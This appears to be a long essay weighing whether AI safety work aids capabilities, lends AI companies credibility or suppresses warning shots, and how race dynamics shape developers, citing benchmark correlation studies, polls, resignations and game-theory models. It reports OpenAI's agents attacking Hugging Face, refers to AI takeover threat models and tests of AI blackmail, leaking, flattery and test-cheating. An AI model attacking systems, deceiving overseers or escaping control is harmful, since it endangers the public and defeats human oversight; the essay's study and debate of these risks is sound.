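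His evidence for the third reason is uneven. He points out that DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do more commercial research, and that Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable, both of which can be checked. He also repeats a rumour, which he says he can't confirm, that Google's managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on the Gemini model.

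A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists jobs at these companies, replied that the organisation disagrees. It thinks working at one of these companies can be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. In its published advice, 80,000 Hours says that the line between safety and capabilities research is extremely fuzzy, and that people have a poor record of predicting which research will help safety. Ellen was astonished to see this uncertainty used in favour of capabilities work. The same uncertainty does also make it hard to predict which research will do harm.

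Ellen answered the familiar objection that the company would just hire someone less careful by saying that it accounts for only one person's decision. If career advisers and other organizations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community might conclude that the companies' work needed restricting. He would rather the companies hired less talented people with worse reputations. His argument therefore depends partly on how many others join the boycott, and a researcher who leaves alone may achieve little of what Ellen hopes for.

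### What safety benchmarks measure

The best data on how safety and capability are related come from studies of benchmarks. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, suspected that some apparent safety progress was just progress in general capabilities. They call this safetywashing, even when it is unintentional. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a safety test, and announce that it has made AI safer.

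Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted sum along which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models, and each model's value became its capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

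ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

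| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Expert science questions, for oversight experiments | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
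| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people write to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

A higher score means a safer model on all of these tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability. MT-Bench is the most relevant to RLHF because it gives higher scores to the kind of answers that people prefer. Its high correlation with capability fits the complaint that training a model to please people is hard to separate from making it better at everything. Other correlations were negative because more capable models were often worse at resisting flattery and knew more that an attacker could use.

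Yet these figures show only that more capable models tend to score higher on certain safety tests. They don't measure the effect that critics of alignment research fear, which is that safety research makes models more capable. When the correlation is high, researchers can more easily raise a safety score by improving the model in general, but the correlation doesn't show that they did so, or that advanced AI will arrive sooner as a result. If a company improved both its safety methods and its models' capabilities every year, its models would rank in the same order on both, even if neither kind of work had helped the other.

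A low correlation doesn't prove that research is harmless, either. Resistance to jailbreaks had a slightly negative correlation with capability, but a model that resists them is easier to sell, so research on it could still increase investment. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't show whether a test is any good. They also left out transparency research, so the study has no figure for interpretability, where publication is most disputed.

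Newer studies find a similar link between safety and capability scores in newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another, though the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The overall patterns held for models from before and after October 2024. BBQ accuracy, a widely reported bias score, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

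Desai and colleagues also found that two tests tended to rank models alike when both used a language model to grade free answers, and that this shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. So when a safety test and a capability test rank models similarly, part of the reason may be that the tests have the same design.

Results for agents are less consistent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. General knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The last figure shrank to −0.16 when they added more models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests also disappeared when they increased the sample from seven models to 18. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory,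 and these changes are a good reason not to rely on any single correlation from a small group of models. They used GPQA to measure capability, although its creators had hoped it would help with oversight experiments.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose correlation with capability stays below a limit. This rule would discourage projects that merely relabel ordinary progress as safety work. But it would allow a project that makes models more profitable without making them smarter, which is what Christiano's critic thinks RLHF did.

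An experiment could reveal more than a correlation can. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests changing a model's personality and checking whether its safety score moves while its general knowledge score stays the same. If so, the safety test probably measures more than ability. Researchers could check a new safety method the same way, by applying it to one model and measuring how both scores change.

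### Replies to the fear

The most common reply is that somebody else would have found the same methods. Christiano was sure that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later, and thought the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have used it or something equally good. When a commenter objected that his research on RLHF must then have been neutral at best, Christiano answered that most scientific work matters because it makes things happen sooner and in a different way. To defend the research this way, he has to show that alignment gained more from the head start than capabilities did.

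Christiano also argues that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI and aren't trying to speed it up, so they should account for only a small part of its progress. The main ingredients of modern language models came from outside alignment research, which supports his argument. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design these models use, and Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI. Still, a single contribution from a small field can have a very large effect, and RLHF is the obvious candidate. Christiano finds the worry about RLHF less convincing than the worry that people motivated by safety helped to train language models at all.

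The risk also varies between subfields. More capable models tend to be worse at resisting flattery and to know more about weapons, so researchers can't fix those faults just by making a model more capable. Work on them is therefore less likely to be capabilities research presented as safety research. It might still help a company release a product sooner. That part of the externality is the hardest to avoid, because almost any safety improvement that companies adopt will make their products easier to sell.

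Other writers worry that alignment research could aid misuse, but they also favor continuing it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment methods may make it easier for malicious people to use AI, but that this alone doesn't justify giving up on alignment. It recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of how people could misuse the method. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment methods could serve censors, rejects a stop to alignment research because badly aligned models already hurt people and more autonomous ones could hurt many more. If the researchers all quit and companies carried on, the companies would build the same systems a little later and know less about how to control them.

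*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argues that a government ban slows everyone, including people who don't care about the risk, while individual withdrawal stops only the work of people who do. The post adds that withdrawal could make a government pause less likely, because officials listen to leading AI researchers and fewer of those researchers would then be worried about AI.

A campaigner can accept all of this but conclude that the fear is a reason to stop development first and do the research afterwards. If governments enforced a halt, nobody could legally use a new alignment method to build a more powerful model, so alignment research would mostly stop speeding up capabilities while the halt lasted. This argument doesn't show that a halt is achievable, and if the halt ended before researchers had solved alignment, companies could use everything published in the meantime.

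### What could settle the size of the effect

Some of this dispute can be tested. Researchers could train one copy of a base model with RLHF and another on the best available sample conversations, then compare their ability, how often they give unacceptable answers, and how many people would pay for them. This would show whether RLHF makes the commercial difference Christiano's critic describes, at least for the models tested. Companies already have some of the evidence, because they know which safety techniques they used in their products and how customers responded.

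Historians could also look for independent inventions. The critic said he would be more willing to believe that RLHF was inevitable if other organizations had set up such teams without influence from Christiano or his colleagues. Interviews and internal documents could show whether any had. Similarly, MIRI could publish its old secrets with their original dates. If others had since discovered the same ideas, the gaps between the dates would show roughly how long secrecy could have delayed their spread. If nobody had found any use for the ideas, the secrecy policy would look unnecessary.

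To estimate the externality in weeks, though, someone also has to judge what would have happened without the research. Christiano believed that the public would have realized how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so on his view ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by less than four months. But OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4. If nobody had developed the method, GPT-4 might have come out later, behaved worse or attracted less money, and no experiment on today's models can show how investors would have reacted.

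## The fear that safety staff lend AI companies credibility and hide warning signs

Safety researchers may help AI companies in ways other than making their models more capable. One argument is that a safety team makes its employer look responsible, which helps the company recruit, reassure regulators and resist stricter rules, while the team has little say in what the company builds. Another is that safety staff fix the faults outsiders would notice, so the public sees fewer warning shots, which are visible AI failures, short of catastrophe, that could change what the public or governments will accept.

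These are mainly reasons to leave a company, since someone who accepts both could continue doing research at a university or a nonprofit such as METR.

### What a safety team does for its employer

In a 2025 essay, Joe Rogero wrote that when engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier AI company, he always says no. He objects that most of the companies' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" without addressing the hard problems of alignment, though he doesn't expect managers to force safety researchers to work on capabilities. He would judge a company by whether it can notice that its safety efforts are failing and stop until it understands more, and he thinks every major company fails that test.

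Rogero doubts that an insider could do much good by sounding the alarm. Senior staff will see the most important information first. A whistleblower can usually act only once, because the company will then keep them away from sensitive work. And there may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so a careful insider may wait too long. He is just as doubtful that insiders can steer a company. He writes that many safety-minded people at OpenAI had already left, some because they weren't getting enough support. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important research, but expects them to use any of it that helps them build more capable AI.

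In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) tells people who hope to influence a frontier company from inside that they are deluded and should quit. She argues that one new employee among a thousand is far more likely to adopt the company's outlook than to change it. In 2016 she had favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to shape. She changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were racing each other.

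Elmore worries most about silence. Some staff have signed agreements not to talk, and some people outside the companies keep quiet because they want a job there or have friends who work there. When a reader asked her what would happen if all the safety-minded staff left, she answered that almost nothing would change at the companies, but that the AI safety movement would become clearer and less impotent. Her answer fits poorly with the argument that these staff lend companies credibility, because a company that could lose them all and carry on as before can't be getting much protection from them. Her case depends instead on what they would say and do after leaving.

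One of her critics replied that a job at a company can give people a better platform, because they learn more there and outsiders take them more seriously. The critic thought a safety paper from Google DeepMind had influenced public debate much more than the same paper from an unknown group would have. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* makes a similar point about former staff, one of whom testified about OpenAI to a Senate committee. It also warns that an AI disaster could damage the reputations of everyone who had worked at the companies.

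*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, advice from 2024, points out that a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens at these companies. The people doing it could also make their company look better than it deserves, so anyone considering such a job has to weigh both effects.

### How much influence safety staff have

The clearest proof of influence would be a case in which a safety team stopped a release that its company's leaders wanted. Rogero, Elmore and the critics who answered them don't discuss any such case.

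Companies have held models back, though. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A forum commenter defending Anthropic noted that the company had run a programme called Project Glasswing for several months instead of releasing its Mythos 5 model. So safety concerns can lead a company to delay or cancel a launch. But outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff made the difference. OpenAI cancelled its release two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when its lawyers, customers and future shareholders all had reasons to want caution.

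Money and computing power are easier to count, but the companies publish little about how they divide them. One forum commenter believed that Anthropic spends more than anyone on prosaic alignment, meaning work on today's models with today's methods, and that OpenAI spends much less despite having similarly capable models. The commenter found Anthropic's models substantially better at resisting jailbreaks, but saw no tenfold difference overall. The spending figures were guesses and the commenter picked the evidence, so the comparison shows little about either company. Another participant defended company jobs, arguing that the most promising safety experiments would each cost tens of millions of dollars in rented computing power, which few other employers could pay for.

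Staff testimony is mixed. A member of OpenAI's alignment team wrote in 2026 that safety staff there did not feel powerless, and that people across the company had heard the warnings "loud and clear". The writer didn't expect outsiders to take this on trust and hoped OpenAI would prove it by its actions. In an older discussion, one participant counted about six people who had publicly criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, though another objected that two of them hadn't given safety policies as a reason for resigning. Neither those who stay nor those who leave are a fair sample, because people who feel ignored are more likely to leave.

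Elmore's claim about silence has some clear exceptions. Evan Hubinger, for example, publicly admitted that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a debate about whether safety staff at frontier companies should call for a halt, one participant wrote that they supported some form of global ban or pause and thought the present system "completely insane". Another disputed that staff members' silence about such views was a major obstacle to a ban. These cases show that people who work at frontier companies sometimes speak out, though not that most feel free to.

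Safety teams have not won AI companies much public trust. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 poll in which 82 percent of American voters didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Sada El-Balad's *استطلاع* describes a Quinnipiac poll from autumn 2026 in which 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Safety teams might still reassure regulators, investors or talented recruits, which polls of the general public can't measure.

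AI companies might keep their credibility even if some safety staff resigned. One forum participant pointed out that the companies employ many people who train models not to flatter users or cheat on tests. Most of them don't think much about the dangers of superintelligence and wouldn't quit, and a company could present them to policymakers as its alignment researchers. A resignation would therefore reduce a company's credibility mainly if the person publicly explained why they left, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

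### The argument from warning shots

After the Hugging Face attack, the head of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, noticed growing support for an old argument against working at frontier companies. He published a reply, which drew a long discussion. With the steps that commenters supplied, the argument runs as follows:

1. Safety staff at frontier companies make visible, non-lethal failures less likely.
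2. They do this largely by fixing surface faults, which leaves the deeper problem unsolved.
3. Visible failures build support for a halt.
4. A halt would do more good than those failures would do harm.

Therefore safety researchers should not work at frontier companies.

He disclosed a conflict of interest. MATS places some trainees with mentors at these companies, and a meaningful share of its graduates later work there. If the argument is right, much of what MATS has done may have been counterproductive, so he had "an obvious incentive to find it wrong". One commenter accused him of choosing a weak argument and presenting it as the main one. Others complained that his title promised an answer to every reason for quitting. He changed the title and added a note that the post dealt only with warning shots.

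He thinks the argument has some merit, because he expects that improved versions of today's training methods will probably not be enough to align the systems he foresees around 2028. But he replies that the next failure might kill people, for instance through a biological weapon or an attack on critical computer systems. Nobody can choose the size of a warning shot in advance, and a researcher who stops fixing faults makes deadly failures more likely as well as useful warnings.

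He also replies that less careful companies will cause warning shots anyway. A critic answered that recent events suggest otherwise, since the biggest incident came from OpenAI, and that waiting for a lagging company to fail could waste valuable time. Another commenter doubted that a careless company's failure would persuade anyone. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, people who follow the industry mostly blamed xAI, whereas they would have been shocked if Anthropic's model had done it. Someone else thought the public wouldn't distinguish between companies this way, because the Chernobyl disaster hurt every nuclear operator, including those with better safety measures.

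xAI, the discussion's rough control group for a company with few far-sighted alignment researchers, bears out this doubt to some extent. Its public failures don't seem to have won a halt much support. This is weak evidence, though, because Grok's failures were offensive more than dangerous, and people could blame them on Elon Musk.

His other main reply is that a pause would need both trained researchers and models reliable enough to help them. If safety staff left now, a later pause might begin with fewer experts and worse tools. The critic who had dismissed the point about stragglers thought that work at the companies teaches people little that would help with more ambitious alignment research, and that they could learn it better elsewhere, but conceded that jobs elsewhere are scarce. Which of them is right depends on the kind of research a pause would be meant to allow.

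### When fixing one fault prevents another fix

The critic makes a fuller case in *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*. One argument, which applies to any safety job, is that companies would pay for much of this work anyway. The other is that safety effort depends on how worried people are. After a visible failure, companies, governments and the public take the risk more seriously and put more effort into safety, which makes further failures less likely. When nothing goes wrong, they become less worried and put in less effort.

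A thermostat works in a similar way. If someone warms a room with an extra heater, the thermostat turns the furnace down, and the room ends up at about the same temperature. Likewise, a researcher who prevents a visible failure also prevents the extra safety work it would have prompted. In the long run, the researcher may have changed almost nothing, even if nobody else would have done that job.

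The comparison no longer holds once an AI is able to take over, because the next failure might be the takeover itself. Strong controls could keep incidents too small for outsiders to notice before that point, but could prevent a catastrophe after it. If safety efforts are likely to be inadequate by then, hiding the earlier warnings does some harm, though only a little according to the post, partly because small early failures might lead companies to prevent the bigger ones that would have changed people's minds.

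The author doesn't know when AI will become able to take over and says it could be soon, so anyone who quits on this reasoning risks leaving just as good controls become essential. The author doesn't advise all safety staff to go, either, arguing that if the people who care about human survival left these jobs, the rest might chase good test scores and produce deceptive models. The author is more favourable to work that doesn't hide failures, such as ambitious alignment research or ways to verify a treaty.

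An invented example shows how sensitive the choice is. Suppose that if a company's whole safety team left, the chance of a serious but non-lethal failure would rise by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that such a failure would have a 5 percent chance of causing a halt, and that a halt would raise the chance of a good outcome by 30 points. The benefit is then:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0015

The team's departure would do harm on balance if it also raised the chance of an irreversible catastrophe by more than 0.15 percentage points. With a 50 percent chance that the failure causes a halt, the limit would be 1.5 points. Nobody can estimate these quantities accurately enough to be confident whether the increase would exceed the limit.

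Researchers may be able to expose warning signs without allowing the harm to occur. One forum participant suggested that they remove a model's safety training in a controlled test and observe its behavior. If the model's output then included plans to attack its maker's servers, they could publish the result. The company could keep fixing faults in its products while publicly disclosing what the test revealed, though its managers might not allow this.

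### Causing harm and declining to prevent it

The member of OpenAI's alignment team advised readers to distrust any plan to make things worse now so they can be better later, writing that people who try this "usually succeed in the former but not in the latter". The head of MATS likewise called it morally fraught to allow warning shots for the greater good.

Their critics distinguish between causing a harm and declining to prevent it. One commenter thought it would be bad to try to cause warning shots, but acceptable to let some harms happen if preventing them would shield a reckless company from the consequences. The person who made the equilibrium argument compared this to choosing a career. Someone who works on AI instead of global health lets people die whom they could have saved, but few would call that choice wrong.

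Another comment describes a serial killer hanging from a cliff. A passer-by could save him, but the killer would then escape, with a 70 percent chance of killing at least ten more people. That is at least seven expected deaths against one, and many people would feel free not to save him. But the passer-by knows fairly well what the killer will do. A researcher who lets an AI system fail relies on a much longer chain of events, in which the failure stays small, the public draws the right lesson, and governments then agree on a halt that works.

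A researcher who keeps the job of monitoring a model but ignores what it does is much closer to causing the harm than one who resigns, because the company and its users are relying on the researcher who stays. When a researcher resigns, the company is free to hire someone else.

### Whether warning shots change opinion

The summer of 2026 should have been a good test of whether warning shots build support for a halt, but Our World in Data points out that most AI surveys capture a single moment and few repeat the same question over many years.

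Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down before the attack. In August 2023, 72 percent of voters said so in a YouGov poll reported by Vox. In January 2026, 59 percent thought AI was moving too quickly, according to a Fox News poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) put the figure at 71 percent in May. In late September, after the attack, an AP-NORC poll put it at 64 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pollsters ask in different ways, so this isn't evidence that worry fell, but there is no sign of a large jump.

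The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent of Americans thought in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack in July, so the August figure isn't a true baseline. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. By September, 69 percent had also followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which might have changed more minds than the attack did.

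Quinnipiac's polls suggest growing fear that AI threatens humanity, but the questions differ. In May 2023, 54 percent thought AI would threaten humanity, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). In the autumn of 2026, 73 percent were worried that future systems might threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with than the 2023 claim. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, had already found that more Americans were using AI while their views of it soured.

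Fear of job losses may explain part of the change. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent a year earlier. In August, McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, linked young people's growing concern to the same fear. The change also differs by political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If one shocking event had caused most of the increase, conservatives would probably have become more worried too.

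Support for a halt depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. In mid-September, 48 percent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and 31 percent opposed it, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45 and 51 percent favoured a pause in each of the six countries surveyed. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, 47 percent of Americans chose that and 30 percent chose a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, largely because most thought the United States had to compete.

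Warning shots may have more influence on people who are already paying attention. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a writer at an AI safety organization recalls once finding it ridiculous that an AI might break out during a test. After the Hugging Face attack, the writer came to think a serious loss of control was likely unless society responds. A commenter replied that awareness "does not fix much" when the people in charge still profit from going faster. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September, but Pointer thought none of the AI bills in Congress was likely to advance soon.

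Elmore offers an explanation for such conversions in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She argues that a warning shot works when people already know that such an event would mean AI is dangerous, recognize it quickly, and can see what to do next. The writer had read about AI risk for years, so the attack confirmed a theory they already knew. If Elmore is right, campaigners do more good by preparing people to understand the next failure than safety staff do by letting it happen.

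*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which supports a halt, gives a longer list of conditions. The event has to come early enough, be sudden, surprising and vivid, and clearly involve AI. It has to turn people against further AI development, and someone has to have a policy ready. A pandemic that began with AI's help would be vivid enough, but investigators might never prove AI's role, and people might want more AI to fight the disease. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, made a lasting impression on Americans because they had to queue for petrol. The 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was more sophisticated but left little impression outside the security community.

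By these standards, the Hugging Face attack was sudden, surprising and plainly the work of AI, but it didn't interrupt most people's daily lives. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that there may never be a warning shot that prompts the right response, and that nobody should wait for one. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that even a large and nearly unmistakable warning might lead to a feeble response or one that backfires. The case for leaving safety jobs to let more failures happen assumes that those failures would prompt the right response, and some of the firmest supporters of a halt doubt this.

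### Which of these claims could be checked

The companies could settle much of the dispute about influence by publishing how often safety staff have asked for a delay and what happened next, how much computing power those staff received, and what employees may say after they leave. Researchers could ask new recruits how much a company's safety work affected their decision to join, and ask legislators whose advice they relied on.

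To separate the effect of a warning shot from that of other news, pollsters could show a random half of their respondents an account of the Hugging Face attack and then ask everyone the same questions about a halt. They could ask again a few months later to see whether any difference had lasted. This would show the effect on opinion, but not whether a change in opinion would lead to a law.

The claims that the next failure would lead to a halt and that worse people would replace the staff who quit are both conditional forecasts. Past incidents give some guidance on both, but they are few and each happened under different political conditions. Whether it is right to let a preventable harm happen in the hope of avoiding a larger one is a value judgment.

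## Race dynamics between companies and countries

A well-meaning company can still build dangerous AI because a less careful rival may overtake it if it slows down alone, and keeping up means accepting much of the risk its rivals accept. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics. Where it is strong, making one company more responsible isn't enough, so a researcher who wants a safer outcome has to change what all the developers do. Jacob Coxon gave this as his reason for leaving Anthropic in September 2026.

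### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, then 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, images and code. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he became worried about superintelligence as models improved at mathematics faster than he expected. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Coxon took his concerns to his managers and considered a safety job at Anthropic, but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI colleague, told him he was right to quit.

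He announced his resignation on September 8 in seven posts on X, most of which appear in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more likely, but that the world wasn't on track to prevent a global race. He wrote that preventing one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

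Coxon asked his colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to "call for different conditions". He didn't ask them to resign. According to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026), he told the New York City Council in October that the most advanced AI development perhaps needed some kind of slowdown. That is much milder than the indefinite halt MIRI wants.

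In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so his account is better evidence of the company's mood than of its safety record. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

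Current staff supported much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both had jobs to lose, but Hubinger agreed with him publicly, and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reports that Marks also said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which confirms the most relevant part of Coxon's account, the companies' motive.

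paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog, adds that two of OpenAI's safety staff also called for the companies to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But paddo points out that they agreed about the danger and not the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, whereas Amodei had just written that slowing the pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

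### Two versions of the race

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers two simple models of the race. In both, developers A and B each decide whether to stop or continue. The invented numbers below show how much each developer values each result, with A's value first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer most wants to continue while the other stops:

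| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by continuing. So A continues whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by stopping. If A stops anyway out of conscience, B wins the race.

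A promise to stop won't help, because A would break it even if it were certain B would keep its own. A large enough penalty would change what each developer prefers. If a government takes 2 points from any developer that continues, continuing is worth 2 when the rival stops and −1 when it doesn't, while stopping is still worth 3 and 0, so both developers prefer to stop. This is why people who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma want enforcement.

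The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that each developer most wants both to stop:

| Stag hunt | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developer A now prefers to stop if developer B does, but stopping alone is still A's worst result. Stopping is worth 4 to A if B also stops and 0 if B continues, while continuing is worth 3 if B stops and 1 if B continues. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B will stop, stopping has an expected value of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing has one of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so A continues. If inspections raise A's estimate to 60 percent, stopping is worth 2.4 and continuing 2.2, so A stops. Each developer will therefore stop without the threat of punishment if it is confident enough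 that the other will stop too.

The two tables differ only in whether a developer would rather win alone or have both developers stop. A developer who expects to profit from winning may prefer to win, while one who thinks the winner's AI would probably kill everyone should prefer that both stop. Convincing developers of the danger could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but each would still need assurance that the other would stop too.

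### How much care a race leaves room for

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how careful developers choose to be in a race to build powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI causes no disaster equals the winner's level of care. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

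In one example, two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a care level of 0.3, the other team will choose slightly less than 0.1 and win, because it prefers an about 10 percent chance of winning safely to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its care level to 0.2. It then wins the race, but with an 80 percent chance of a disaster that neither team wanted. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a care level of 0.4 and still win, because losing would bother the other team less.

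Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more care when they know less. If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A team that can't tell how far ahead or behind it is has less reason to sacrifice safety to win.

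These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't estimates of the real risk. The model assumes one winner, no government and no way to make an agreement. Its results are less alarming if skill matters much more than cutting corners, since the best team could then be careful and still win. But it shows how a race can produce a result that every participant would call reckless.

### Joining the most careful racer

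People who accept all this can draw opposite conclusions about their careers. They may decide that somebody will win the race, so it's best to help the most careful company win. Or they may decide that speeding up a careful company makes everybody race harder, so it's best to leave and demand a binding stop. Coxon acted on both conclusions within four months.

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 70 percent if the careful company wins and 40 percent if another company does. If the careful company has a 40 percent chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 52 percent. If a group of talented researchers joins and raises its chance of winning to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to 55 percent. But if the tighter race also makes every company less careful, and so lowers both the 70 and the 40 by five points, the overall chance falls to 50 percent. These numbers are invented,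 but they show why the two sides need to argue about how much more careful the company is and how much its progress pushes the others to go faster.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to find a middle way by getting companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". If that works, a careful company makes its rivals safer even when it doesn't win, so Anthropic's case for taking part goes beyond winning.

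Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this happens. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages other companies to race too. He thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate", so its good example doesn't make up for the racing. He also notes that a company in second place can still set an example.

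Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone, according to The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives*. Coxon considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, but he didn't think any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

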